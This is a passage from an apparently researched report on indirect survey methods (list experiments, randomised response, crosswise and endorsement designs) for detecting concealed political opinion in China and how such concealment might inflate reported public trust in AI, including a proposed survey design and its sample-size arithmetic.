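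List estimates are noisy, so the method might simply have missed a real effect. Li, Lü and colleagues reply that the estimates were near zero or negative, and that a more precise method would give the same answer. That is a little too confident, since a noisy estimate near zero is still compatible with a modest positive effect. Undercounting could also differ between groups. If older villagers, who receive the rural pension, lose track of long lists more often than other people, the list would understate their trust and hide a real effect of the pension.

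They also used the direct answers about trust, rather than the lists, to study the rural pension in two ways that should remove any concealment that stays constant. First, they followed the same people over time. If a man always adds two points to his rating out of caution, he adds them both before and after his pension begins, so the change between the two ratings is still accurate. Second, they compared people just under 60 with people just over 60, the age at which rural residents can start to draw the pension, because people have no obvious reason to become suddenly more or less cautious when they turn 60. In both cases the effect on trust was close to zero, as in the list data.

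This makes it more likely that the rural pension did little to increase trust in county officials. It is weaker evidence that concealment produced the misleading result, because following the same people over time also removes every other fixed difference between those with and without pensions, such as where they grew up or how trusting they are by nature. Those differences could have produced the original correlation even if nobody was hiding anything.

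It is also hard to guess in advance which groups hide their views most. Li, Lü and colleagues compared four earlier studies of China and found contradictory results for age and Party membership, but one pattern was clearer. People with more education, higher incomes and urban registration, who have more to lose, rarely refuse to answer a sensitive question but are more likely to give a false answer. Robinson and Tannenberg likewise found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust while people with low incomes did not.

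Wealthier, better-educated and urban people were also the strongest supporters of social credit, so part of that support may be caution, even though they seldom avoid political questions. However, caution may not explain the support of better-educated people, because graduates were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the regime than people who had finished only early middle school even in the USC list experiments, which hid individual answers. The clearest sign in those surveys that some groups concealed their views more than others was the difference between ethnic groups. In June 2020, ethnic minorities were slightly more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but their support was about 20 points lower in the list experiment.

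Fear may not be the only reason people overstate their support. Nicholson and Huang measured how much people adjust their behavior to make a good impression, a trait psychologists call self-monitoring. People who scored high on it overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, but there was no such difference for local government or the term limit. The researchers infer that people praise the central government partly out of politeness, though they still think fear matters most.

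### Bias against precision

Blair and colleagues found that support for authoritarian regimes is exaggerated by 14 points on average, with an interval of 7 to 21 points around that average. Single settings should vary much more, with half falling between about 5 and 24 points and 95 percent between minus 14 and 42. Every Chinese estimate, from Tang's 4 points to the USC team's 35, lies within the 95 percent range, so the disagreement among them is about what one would expect.

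People understated their opposition to a regime by about 8 points, a smaller bias in the opposite direction. The researchers found almost no bias on questions about racial or religious prejudice, where they had expected people to hide their views.

List estimates are so imprecise that Blair and colleagues do not recommend them to everyone who worries about dishonest answers. They compare a list with a direct question by the typical size of each method's total error, which is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. Of the 264 list experiments they examined, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Another 107 were large enough to be more accurate than a direct question but too small to show reliably that any bias existed. Only 59 were large enough for both.

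For measuring support for an authoritarian regime, a list experiment has a much smaller typical error than a direct question. With 2,000 respondents, a direct question with a bias of 14 points has a typical error of √(14² + 1.1²), or about 14 points, compared with about 4 points for the list.

This calculation assumes that the list has no bias. If people undercount by u points, the list's typical error becomes √(u² + 4.1²). With the 9 points that Castro lost in Russia in 2015, the error is about 10 points, and the list is still better than the direct question. With the 22 points of 2021, the error is about 22 points, and the list is much worse. The two methods are equally good when undercounting reaches about 13 points. A researcher in China with 2,000 respondents and no placebo list can't tell whether undercounting is above or below that level.

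## Other indirect methods, checked against a referendum and a political purge

List experiments are one of several ways to learn what a group thinks without learning what any individual member thinks. To compare these methods properly, researchers need a question whose true answer they already know. They almost never have one for private opinions, but a 2011 referendum in Mississippi provided one.

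### A vote the polls got wrong

In November 2011 Mississippi voted on a "personhood" amendment, which would have written into the state constitution that life begins at conception. In a telephone poll the day before, 44 percent of likely voters said they would vote against it and 11 percent were undecided, but 57.6 percent voted against it. Even if every undecided voter had opposed it, the total would have been only 55 percent, and the poll made no comparable error about anything else on the ballot. Many people evidently didn't want to tell a stranger that they opposed an anti-abortion measure.

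Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used the result to test four ways of asking. Mississippi's public records show who voted but not how, so a survey firm could phone 2,655 people who had voted. The researchers chose 19 counties where they expected the most concealment, because the "no" vote there was surprisingly high given the support for the Republican candidate for governor. In those counties, 65.3 percent had voted "no".

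When asked directly, 30 percent said they had voted "no" and 45 percent said "yes". Almost 20 percent refused to say or claimed not to know, and the rest said they hadn't voted, although the records showed they had. Among people who answered "yes" or "no", 40 percent said "no", which is 25 points too low.

### Letting chance answer

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides each person's answer behind a chance event. Suppose the woman with the phone is asked to agree or disagree with "I distrust the government's use of AI". She first rolls a die and shows nobody the result. If it lands on 1 she must answer "no", and if it lands on 6 she must answer "yes", whatever she thinks. On any other number she tells the truth. Nobody who sees her "yes" can be sure that it is her own opinion, but the researchers know how often a die lands on 6, so they can remove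 the forced answers from the total:

observed share of "yes" = 1/6 + (2/3) × true share

If 40 percent of people answer "yes", the true share is (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 35 percent. The die makes the estimate less precise, so with 2,000 respondents the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a typical direct question and 4.1 for a typical list experiment.

In Mississippi, respondents tossed a coin instead and answered "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment. The share of "yes" answers was therefore 1/2 + (1/2) × the share who had voted for it. Of those who answered, 68.5 percent said "yes", which means 37 percent had voted for the amendment and 63 percent against. That was two points from the official count.

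In an endorsement experiment, researchers ask people to rate a policy and tell a random half of them that a person or group backs it. If support is higher among those who heard the name, people probably like the backer. Rosenfeld and colleagues reversed this by asking people to rate Governor Phil Bryant and telling half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. Favourable ratings fell from 67.5 to 63.1 percent.

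Converting a four-point drop in the governor's ratings into a share of "no" voters requires a statistical model. The model assumes that hearing about the campaign raised or lowered each person's opinion of Bryant by some unobserved amount, that these amounts follow a bell curve, and that everyone whose opinion fell had voted "no". The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

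The table gives each method's error when Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated the vote county by county and weighted respondents to resemble the voters. A minus sign means the estimate of the "no" vote was too low.

| Method | People asked | Gave no answer (%) | Average error (points) | Typical error in one county (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19 | −23.6 | 24.2 |
| List experiment | 1,352 | 2 | −14.9 | 16.8 |
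| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | under 1 | +6.9 | 11.8 |
| Randomised response | 943 | 13 | +4.0 | 7.5 |

The list experiment did worst of the three indirect methods, underestimating the "no" vote. Undercounting can't be the reason, because the extra item was having voted "yes", so undercounting would have inflated the "no" vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues found signs that the extra item had changed how people counted the others, but they couldn't say why. Lists underestimated support for harmless politicians in Russia and overestimated support for the amendment in Mississippi, so a list can evidently be wrong in either direction.

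### How far to trust the ranking

Only about 5 percent of the people the firm tried to reach took part. If "no" voters were more or less willing to answer the phone than others, every method's estimate would be off by a similar amount, because the survey assigned questions at random. The differences between methods are therefore more reliable than each method's measured error. The direct question's error is also larger than it would be in an ordinary place, because the researchers chose counties with a lot of concealment.

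Randomised response depends on people following odd instructions, and some didn't. Respondents first practised with a question about whether they had voted. All of them had, so every answer should have been "yes", but about 8 percent said "no". Similar mistakes on the amendment question would have produced false "no" answers. The correction for the coin doubles these, so eight points of them would add 16 points to the estimated "no" vote. The method might have come close partly because such mistakes moved its estimate towards the actual result. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether counties with more wrong "no" answers in the practice round also had higher estimates of the "no" vote and found that they didn't, which is reassuring but not decisive.

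Respondents also reported heads too often. Of those willing to say how the practice toss had landed, 65 percent said heads. If 65 percent had also answered "yes" automatically on the amendment, the estimated "no" vote would be 90 percent, which is absurd. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead corrected for people who skip the toss and got 55 percent, ten points too low. Because these corrections give such different results, the four-point error in the table may be partly luck.

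### Identical or different

The crosswise model needs no die or coin. A respondent reads two statements together, such as "I distrust the government's use of AI" and "My mother's birthday is in January or February". She doesn't answer either one. She only reports whether her two answers would be identical (both "yes" or both "no") or different. Researchers know roughly how many people have mothers born in those months. Let p be that share, about 1/6, and let λ be the share of respondents who choose "identical". The share who distrust the government is then

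π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

If 60 percent choose "identical", the formula gives (0.60 + 0.167 − 1) ÷ (0.333 − 1), or 35 percent.

The crosswise model became popular because it repeatedly produced higher estimates of drinking, cheating and drug use than direct questions did, and researchers assumed that higher estimates were more accurate. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested that assumption on 1,685 members of a German online panel. They asked about excessive drinking and about two things that almost nobody in the panel could truthfully report, receiving a donated organ and having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Asked directly, nobody reported a donated organ and two of 547 people reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8 and 5 percent. The crosswise estimate for excessive drinking was also 12 percentage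 points higher than the direct one, but the false positives make it unclear how much of that difference was real.

Careless answering is an obvious possible cause of the errors. Someone who ticks at random chooses "identical" half the time, so the formula estimates that half of such respondents hold the view. If 16 percent of respondents tick at random, the estimate for a trait that nobody has will be 8 percent. But Höglinger and Diekmann couldn't attribute the errors to carelessness alone. Rushing through the instructions, badly chosen harmless questions and the lack of a "don't know" option each seemed to account for some of them.

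False positives matter most when nearly everyone gives the same answer, as on questions about China's leaders. If 95 percent of people sincerely support a leader and 16 percent of respondents tick at random, the crosswise estimate would be 88 percent. A researcher comparing it with the direct answers would wrongly conclude that 7 percent of people were hiding their lack of support.

Wrong answers can cancel out and leave a correct total. In a further test, Höglinger and Diekmann asked about a school qualification and compared the results with the same people's earlier reports. The model wrongly assigned the trait to 7 percent of people without it, but missed enough people with it that the total was almost exactly right. Rosenfeld and colleagues could check only totals, so errors may have cancelled out in Mississippi too.

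### What fear of the state does to these methods

The Mississippi voters were probably worried about disapproval, and it was enough that an interviewer couldn't be sure how they had voted. A person who fears the state may want more protection than that. With the die, if 35 percent of people distrust the government's use of AI, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular respondent distrusts it from 35 to 73 percent, because most "yes" answers are honest. The crosswise model gives the same figure for people who answer "different", although few respondents are likely to work that out. A 73 percent chance wouldn't be enough for an official who punishes people only on proof, but respondents can't know how much proof an official would want.

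The die roll also requires some loyal people to give the disloyal answer, and a nervous person who rolls a 6 may say "no" anyway. If half of the people who roll a 6 do this, the share of "yes" answers falls from 40 to about 32 percent, and the estimate of distrust falls from 35 to 22.5 percent. The problem is worse in an online survey with an on-screen die, since the phone may be recording the roll.

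The crosswise model avoids forced answers, and neither "identical" nor "different" sounds like a confession. However, it protects respondents only if nobody else knows their answer to the harmless question. A foreign researcher is unlikely to know a respondent's mother's birthday, but the Chinese police can find it in the household registration records they keep. A better question would ask about something officials could not easily look up, such as a childhood friend's birthday, although it would be hard to convince a suspicious respondent that this made any difference.

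Endorsement experiments protect respondents best, because no individual's answer reveals what she thinks of the backer. Researchers have used them for that reason in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where roughly 40 percent of people refuse direct questions about militant groups. The method would be harder to use to measure opinion of the Chinese government. If respondents assume that the state backs any AI policy in a survey, naming it as a backer adds no information, and the groups shown and not shown the endorsement will answer alike whatever they think of the state. If the survey names Xi Jinping, people may rate the policy higher out of caution, and the researchers would mistake that caution for support for him.

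### A survey interrupted by a purge

Researchers can't repeat the Mississippi check in China, because it needs a secret vote on the survey question, with a real chance of either result and an honest count. Chinese citizens don't vote for their national leaders. Russians do, but the government that frightens survey respondents also runs the election, so a survey that matched the official result might be distorted in the same way. Researchers can instead look for a moment when criticism suddenly became riskier and see whether survey answers changed.

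On the evening of 25 September 2006, Chinese national television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its Shanghai chief and a Politburo member, and was investigating him for corruption. Chinese media repeated the charges, while most foreign media described a power struggle between Hu Jintao, the national leader, and a Shanghai faction loyal to his predecessor. Chen was a local man and well liked, with the highest approval rating of any mayor in a 2002 survey of ten cities.

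Interviewers for the Chinese General Social Survey, a national survey run by Renmin University, happened to be working in Shanghai at the time. They had questioned 119 people there before the announcement and questioned another 281 afterwards. Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, compared the two groups, and used respondents in 11 other provinces to remove any change that was happening everywhere:

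effect of the purge = (Shanghai after − Shanghai before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Three questions measured expressed support: whether people agreed that "following the government can never be wrong", whether economic growth made more democracy unnecessary, and whether government decisions should override the courts. Three less obvious questions stood in for private opinion: how happy people were, whether the courts always side with the government in major cases, and which group had gained most in the past ten years, with government officials among the choices. People who believed the corruption story should have become happier at seeing corruption punished and more likely to name officials. People who saw a political purge should have become less happy and more cynical about the courts.

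After the announcement, expressed support in Shanghai rose by about 0.35 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to roughly the 64th percentile. The combined score on the less obvious questions fell by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, which would move the same person from the middle to about the 30th percentile. People were less happy and thought the courts less independent, but they were hardly more likely to say that officials had gained most.

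The fall is better established than the rise. With 119 interviews before the purge, the margin of error on the rise in expressed support runs from about zero to 0.7 standard deviations, and the rise is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Jiang and Yang's case for concealment needs both changes, because a fall alone would show only that people in Shanghai were upset.

### Were they hiding anything?

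Happiness is an imperfect measure of political opinion, because a Shanghai resident could have been sad to lose Chen and still sincerely impressed by a central government strong enough to remove him. Jiang and Yang tested for this. If people had come to admire a stronger state, they should have wanted it to run more industries, and perhaps expected their own families to do better, but neither answer changed significantly.

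They also tested whether the same people showed both changes. After the purge, respondents who expressed more support than their background predicted tended to score lower on the less obvious questions. This correlation was weak, at about −0.18, but there was no significant correlation before the purge.

After the announcement, respondents expressed more support to older interviewers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for every ten years of age. Interviewers' age had no significant effect before the announcement, although the 119 interviews from that period could easily have missed one. Some interviewers were students and others were laid-off workers, and an older stranger at the door looks more like an official than a student does. An interviewer's age probably didn't change what anyone privately thought of the government, so this pattern also suggests that some respondents overstated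 their support.

Concealment is therefore the most likely explanation, but Jiang and Yang measured a change, so the amount of concealment before the purge remains unknown. They also measured it in standard deviations, which can't be converted into a percentage of people who lied. The weeks after a purge are unusual, so the result may not apply to other periods. For interpreting other surveys, the study's most useful finding is that answers to the same questions, asked by the same organisation, suddenly became less reliable because of an event unrelated to the survey.

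### Who hid the most

The gap between the two kinds of answer grew most among the richest fifth, graduates, daily internet users and public employees. These groups overlap heavily, so the four results are closer to one finding. Each group is also small. Graduates, for example, made up 23 percent of the Shanghai sample, or about 93 people across both periods. The gap also grew sharply among people aged 50 to 60, who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution, when an unorthodox opinion could ruin a family.

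Jiang and Yang's explanation is that people hide an opinion only if they have both a source of information that leads them to disagree and something to lose. Private-sector employees fit this well. Their scores on the less obvious questions fell even more than those of public employees, but they didn't express more support, presumably because their jobs didn't depend on the state. Party members fit it less well, since neither measure changed significantly for them, though the sample included few of them.

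Online surveys about AI have many graduates and daily internet users on their panels. If the Shanghai findings hold elsewhere, these are the people most likely to answer falsely when the political climate changes.

### Clues in ordinary surveys

Researchers can also look for caution in existing surveys. Truex and Shen take the share of people who skip questions about their government, democracy and human rights, and subtract the share who skip harmless questions, such as how satisfied they are with life, to allow for those who have no opinion. Truex used this kind of evidence to estimate that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime. He notes that in data from the 1980s, too, women, farmers, older people and the less educated were the most likely to say "I don't know".

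Any count of "don't know" answers may miss the most frightened people, and Uzbekistan is a likely example. In the World Values Survey, fewer than 3 percent of respondents in Uzbekistan said they lacked confidence in their government, and fewer than 2 percent declined to answer. By the non-response test, Uzbeks were among the most candid people in the world. The method is more useful for comparing groups within one country, or the same country over time, than for ranking countries by how frightened their people are.

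Another indirect method compares people who suspect that the government sent the interviewer with people who don't. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022) extended this comparison to more than 228,000 respondents in 37 African countries. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how much concealment raises a national figure. Suppose 40 percent of respondents suspect the government, and they report 25 points more trust than the others. If caution explains the whole difference, it has raised the national figure by 10 points (0.40 × 25). But the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect their answers, which would make the estimate less reliable.

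This takes one extra question at the end of a survey, when it can no longer influence the other answers, and it would be easy to add to a survey about AI. It would also be better than the common alternative of leaving out countries with suspiciously high trust figures. *Autocratic trust bias*, Tannenberg's earlier working paper, reports that some researchers exclude countries such as China and Vietnam for this reason.

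### Reaction times

Psychologists try to get around deliberate answers by timing people's responses. In a single-target implicit association test, a respondent sorts words as fast as she can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, words about the government share a key with words like "trustworthy", and in another they share a key with words about distrust. If she is faster in the first round, the researchers conclude that she associates the government with trust. Few people can control differences of a fraction of a second, so the test should be hard to fake.

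Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, in *In Government We Trust*, gave this test to people in China and found that, on the whole, they associated their government with trust. However, a person's result was unrelated to how much trust they reported. Educated and urban people had more implicit trust than others but reported less trust. If the test measures private opinion, this counts against the idea that educated city-dwellers exaggerate their support. The test may instead measure associations people absorbed at school, which can persist after they change their minds as adults.

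*Implicit attitudes toward an authoritarian regime* (2019) found that about 58 percent of respondents in Egypt had positive implicit attitudes towards President Sisi. Implicit and stated views of him matched less well than in similar studies of democratic leaders, as one would expect if some people were careful about what they said. The mismatch was most common among government employees and Coptic Christians, who tended to state positive views but have neutral or negative implicit ones. Government employees, like their counterparts in Shanghai, depend on the state for their jobs.

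The USC team that ran the 2020 list experiments on Xi objects that these tests give people less anonymity than a list. A list hides each person's opinion from everyone, but timing key presses on a computer produces a score for each person. Someone who believes the state monitors her phone could be nervous throughout the test. The team makes the same objection to studies that infer political feeling from people's reactions to something else, such as Stockmann and colleagues' experiments with television ratings.

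The objection is fair, but it applies more to the decision to take part than to the score. Fear may stop people from starting the test, or make them slow down and sort the words carefully, but it is less obvious how it would make them faster at pairing the government with trust. Huang and colleagues' sample was unrepresentative in any case. In it, 65 percent had a four-year degree, compared with 7 percent of Chinese adults. Party members made up 26 percent of the sample but 10 percent of adults, and people aged 60 or older made up less than 1 percent of the sample but about a quarter of adults.

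## How much concealment could change the AI trust figures

Nobody seems to have used an indirect method to study attitudes to AI in an authoritarian state, at least in English-language research. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies list experiments, one such method, to AI, but the respondents are AI models. The nearest study of people, *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), is about cheating with ChatGPT. It surveyed 1,386 undergraduates in May 2023 at a regional university in Vietnam, a one-party state. When asked directly, 9.6 percent admitted cheating, but the list experiment's estimate was 23.7 percent. The margin of error on that 14-point gap is also about 14 points. For plans to cheat in future, the two methods gave almost the same figure, about 22 percent.

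The Vietnamese students had reason to fear expulsion, but not the police. Philip Newton used a modified list experiment to estimate that 22 percent of the British students he surveyed had cheated with AI in 2023/24, so the Vietnamese result may have little to do with dictatorship. The size of any correction to the Chinese figures on AI therefore has to come from research on support for governments.

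### Subtracting 14 and 28.5 points

Two estimates could be used to adjust the AI trust figures for concealment. Blair and colleagues found an average of 14 points for support for authoritarian regimes, and the USC team found 28.5 points for China.

| Survey | China, as reported (%) | Minus 14 | Minus 28.5 | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, trust AI | 87 | 73 | 58.5 | 32 |
| KPMG, benefits outweigh risks | 69 | 55 | 40.5 | 35 |

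Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) covers only five countries. If 14 points are subtracted from China's trust figure, it still leads Brazil (67 percent). If 28.5 points are subtracted, China drops to second but stays well ahead of Germany (39), Britain (36) and the United States.

The ranking changes more in KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covers 47 countries and places China second, behind Nigeria (74 percent). If China's figure were 55 percent, it would fall behind Egypt and tie with India and Saudi Arabia for third. At 40.5 percent, it would rank 26th, next to Japan and Italy and just below the overall average of 42 percent, and its lead over the United States would shrink from 34 points to 5.5.

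Correcting only China's figure is unfair, because Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also punish criticism. Subtracting 14 points from all four would leave China tied with India for second place. Subtracting 28.5 would put Saudi Arabia and the Emirates below Australia, whose 30 percent is the lowest of the 47 figures. That is possible, but it is a reason to doubt that a correction this large applies everywhere.

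The starting figures are uncertain too. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), published months before the 87 percent figure, put Chinese trust in AI at 72 percent. The 15-point gap between these two surveys by the same firm is as large as the smaller correction, and fear of the state probably didn't change enough in less than a year to explain it. With 72 as the starting figure, the corrected figures would be 58 and 43.5, both still above the American 32.

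The borrowed gaps are also averages. Blair and colleagues expect the bias in individual settings to range from about minus 14 to 42 points. Correcting for bias in that range would put KPMG's Chinese figure between 27 and 83 percent.

### Do people hide doubts about AI as they hide doubts about the Party?

Subtracting a fixed number of points from the AI trust figures assumes that as many people conceal doubts about AI as about the government. The share of doubters who speak openly is a better guide to how frightened people are, and it can be compared across subjects.

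In the USC surveys, about 5 percent of respondents openly declined to support Xi Jinping, while the list experiments suggested that at least 30 percent did not support him. So at most one in six of them said so openly. In KPMG's survey, 31 percent of Chinese respondents did not say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If people were equally guarded about AI, the true share would be at least six times that, or 186 percent, which is impossible. People must therefore be much more open about AI than about Xi.

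Nicholson and Huang's results give two other estimates of how candid doubters are. On local government, 28 percent of respondents openly withheld trust, compared with 33 percent in the list estimate, so about 85 percent of doubters were candid. Applying that rate to AI would lower KPMG's trust figure from 69 to about 63 percent and Edelman's from 87 to about 85. On the central government, 10 percent openly withheld trust, compared with 23 percent in the list estimate, so about 43 percent of doubters were candid. That rate would lower Edelman's figure to 70 percent and KPMG's to 29, below Australia's. Both rates come from noisy lists without placebos, but they show that the size of the correction depends heavily on whether respondents treat a question about AI more like one about local government or one about the central government.

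There is good evidence that criticizing AI in general feels more like criticizing the city council. In KPMG's survey, 67 percent of Chinese respondents reported moderate or high concern about AI's negative effects. This was the lowest share of the 47 countries, but still a majority willing to tell a foreign firm they were worried. Job loss was their main concern or tied for it, and Chinese officials and newspapers also raise it publicly. Some people will even voice concern about cameras. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* reports that 80 percent of respondents to a survey by a Chinese newspaper's think tank were concerned about how facial recognition affects them and their data. The students Corvino and Li surveyed put surveillance at the top of their list of AI risks.

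Respondents could also avoid a risky answer without claiming to be enthusiastic, by calling AI's benefits and risks balanced. In the China summary of KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), about 21 percent chose that answer, and only 10 percent said the risks outweigh the benefits. If 28.5 percent of respondents said the benefits were greater but believed the risks were, the true split would be 40.5 percent for benefits and 38.5 for risks. KPMG found a similar split, 38 to 37, across the advanced economies. The larger correction would therefore make Chinese opinion resemble that of an average rich country, which is possible but doesn't fit well with how much more Chinese people use AI.

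### Questions about the state's own AI

The argument is weaker for questions that bring in the government. KPMG asked whether existing laws and safeguards make AI safe, and 69 percent agreed in China, against 29 percent in the United States. That 40-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap on benefits and risks, and caution could have widened it. But agreement was higher in India (73 percent) and Nigeria (70 percent), and Chinese respondents were the most likely to know of an AI law or policy in their country, at 49 percent.

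Edelman asked how comfortable people were with their government's use of AI. At least two thirds of Chinese respondents said they were, compared with at most 30 percent of Americans. This is the AI question closest to those in the USC surveys, so subtracting the full 28.5 points may be appropriate. China would still be at least 7 points ahead.

In the parallel surveys reported in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026), Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most to govern AI and their rival's least. A Chinese respondent who ranks Beijing first may be favoring their own government, as Americans do.

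If fear inflated answers about AI, reported enthusiasm should be higher in less democratic countries, and it is. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared KPMG's 47 national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. Acceptance of AI, belief that it is trustworthy and trust in it were all higher where democracy was weaker. After controls for income, age, education and knowledge of AI, a five-point difference in the index was associated with a difference of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on seven-point scales, and the result for trust was no longer statistically significant.

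Kiss and Rosa-García treat the answers as sincere. They suggest, for example, that people who are used to opaque decisions by officials mind opaque decisions by machines less. Concealment would produce the same pattern. But the pattern remained when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt, where respondents have the most to fear. The remaining data still included some less democratic countries, such as Türkiye and Singapore. The result therefore doesn't rule out fear, but it does suggest that fear is not the main reason enthusiasm varies between countries.

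### American answers may be wrong too

All these comparisons treat the American figure as accurate. In a study by University of Chicago researchers, *Underreporting of AI use*, 338 university students reported how much they and their peers used AI. According to the broadcaster KQED, the two answers differed by 30 points. The students may have understated their own use, overestimated other people's, or both. The researchers suspect the cause is shame, because students don't want others to think they can't do the work themselves.

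Nobody has measured how many people hide their approval of AI, which is different from hiding their use of a chatbot. But where disliking AI is fashionable, some people who like it may not say so. If 5 percent of Americans hid their approval in KPMG's survey, the true American figure would be 40 percent, and China's lead after the larger correction would disappear.

### A study to measure it

One well-designed survey in China could replace most of this borrowing. Nicholson and Huang's separate lists for central government, local government and the term limit are a good model, because concealment differed so much between the three. An AI survey should likewise separate the technology, the companies and the state. It could divide respondents at random into six groups:

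| Group | What its members answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | How many of four harmless statements they agree with |
| 2 | The same four, plus "AI does more good than harm" |
| 3 | The same four, plus "I trust the companies that make AI" |
| 4 | The same four, plus "I trust the government's use of AI" |
| 5 | The same four, plus a placebo statement |
| 6 | Direct questions about AI, the companies, the government and the placebo |

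The direct questions should offer only "agree" and "disagree", to match the lists. If a separate group answers them, nobody sees a sensitive statement twice. Nguyen and Goto similarly put their direct questions only to students who had seen the short list. They also chose some harmless statements that most students would accept and others that most would reject, so that few would have to report agreeing with none or all. Fewer than 9 percent did either.

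The choice of placebo matters most. Russian respondents undercounted when lists contained politicians but not when they contained facts about the respondents themselves, so the placebo should be an opinion. It should also be about as popular as AI, in case undercounting grows with popularity. "Washing machines do more good than harm" might work, if a pilot showed that enough people disagreed with it. A statement about high-speed rail wouldn't work, because the state is proud of its rail network.

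The statement about the government should not describe what the government does with AI. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) told people in Russia and four other countries how governments could misuse digital systems, and approval fell. A statement that mentions cameras or protesters would therefore change the opinions it is meant to measure.

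### How many people it needs

Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap. At the usual 5 percent significance level, this requires a standard error no larger than the gap divided by 2.8, or 3.57 points for a 10-point gap.

Suppose that the counts on the short list have a variance of 0.8 and those on the long list 1.0, which is typical. With n people in each group:

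(0.8 + 1.0) ÷ n = 0.0357², so n ≈ 1,410

The two groups would need about 2,800 people in total. The standard errors in the Vietnamese study imply larger variances, about 0.97 and 1.21, which would raise the total to 3,400. That study compared 924 students on past cheating and 919 on plans to cheat, so it could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

These totals don't account for artificial deflation. If researchers measure it with a placebo list that has its own short list and its own respondents, subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance. Each of the four groups must then double to about 2,800 people to keep the same precision, so a single question about AI would take more than 11,000 people.

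Using the same four harmless statements throughout is much cheaper, because the short list then cancels out:

(AI list − short list) − (placebo list − short list) = AI list − placebo list

The variance is now (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ n, so about 1,570 people per group are enough. Covering all three AI questions takes six groups, or roughly 9,400 people. The direct answers add some error, so the smallest gap the survey could reliably detect would be about 11 points. The short list is still worth including because it shows how large the undercounting is.

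This survey could detect a bias of 28.5 points. It would probably miss a bias of 5 points, which is about what the local government rate implies for AI in general. Detecting one that small would take nearly 38,000 people, four times as many as this survey had. Comparing the three AI lists needs no placebo, because undercounting should affect them about equally. If people conceal more about the government's AI than about AI in general, that comparison is the most likely to show it.

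### Permission, surveillance and risk

Rules that China issued in 2004 required foreign organisations to work through licensed Chinese firms and to obtain official approval for social surveys. If foreign researchers ran this survey, an official would read the list, including the statement about the government, before any respondent did.

Edelman asked Chinese respondents about the government's use of AI, but it asked only people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI and where they stood politically. This suggests that researchers could probably ask people in China about the government's AI, as long as they left out its leaders.

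A list also protects people less on a phone than on paper. The survey platform records which version each person saw and what number she entered, so a floor effect would expose anyone who saw the statement about the government and entered 0, which means she agreed with none of the statements. The direct group has no protection. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, advise using the strongest available anonymity where people fear punishment, and warn that complicated formats can confuse respondents or make a subject seem more sensitive. They also cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. A survey in China should ask for an age band and a province instead of a date of birth and a postcode, and should pay people without linking their answers to a WeChat account.

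A consent form that is honest about surveillance may also discourage people from answering. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding respondents that the government might be able to see what they did online made them 3.3 points less likely to answer sensitive questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Telling another group that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference.

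An ethics board would want respondents in China to have much the same information that Karpa's reminder gave people in Kazakhstan. With this warning, more people will decline to answer and the rest will probably be more cautious, but it should stay because leaving it out would expose people to a risk they haven't agreed to. Everyone would read it before the random split, so it would affect all six groups alike, though it might raise the level of concealment that the survey is trying to measure.

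The Chinese partner firm would carry more of the risk than the foreign researchers, who can publish an unwelcome result from abroad. The firm holds the licence, and its staff live in China. The lack of known cases against respondents does not show that a company would be safe if its name appeared on a study reporting that millions of people secretly distrust the government. The partner should see the full design, including what a large gap would mean, before it signs.

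A smaller first survey would avoid most of these problems. It would keep only the statement about AI in general, the placebo, the short list and the direct questions on those two subjects. It would need about 6,300 people, and its questions would be no more sensitive than those KPMG and Edelman have already asked openly in China. It would also test the figures newspapers quote most often.

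## Public opinion data used to set the values of AI models

AI developers and researchers already use surveys to decide what views a model should express. Chatbots answer questions about politics, religion and family life, and many researchers want the answers to reflect what people in different countries think. They compare a model's answers with published polls, turn poll answers into training data, or ask members of the public how an AI should behave. Concealed criticism can distort the comparisons and the training data, but it has little effect on the public consultations because hardly anyone in authoritarian states takes part in them.

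### Comparing models with polls

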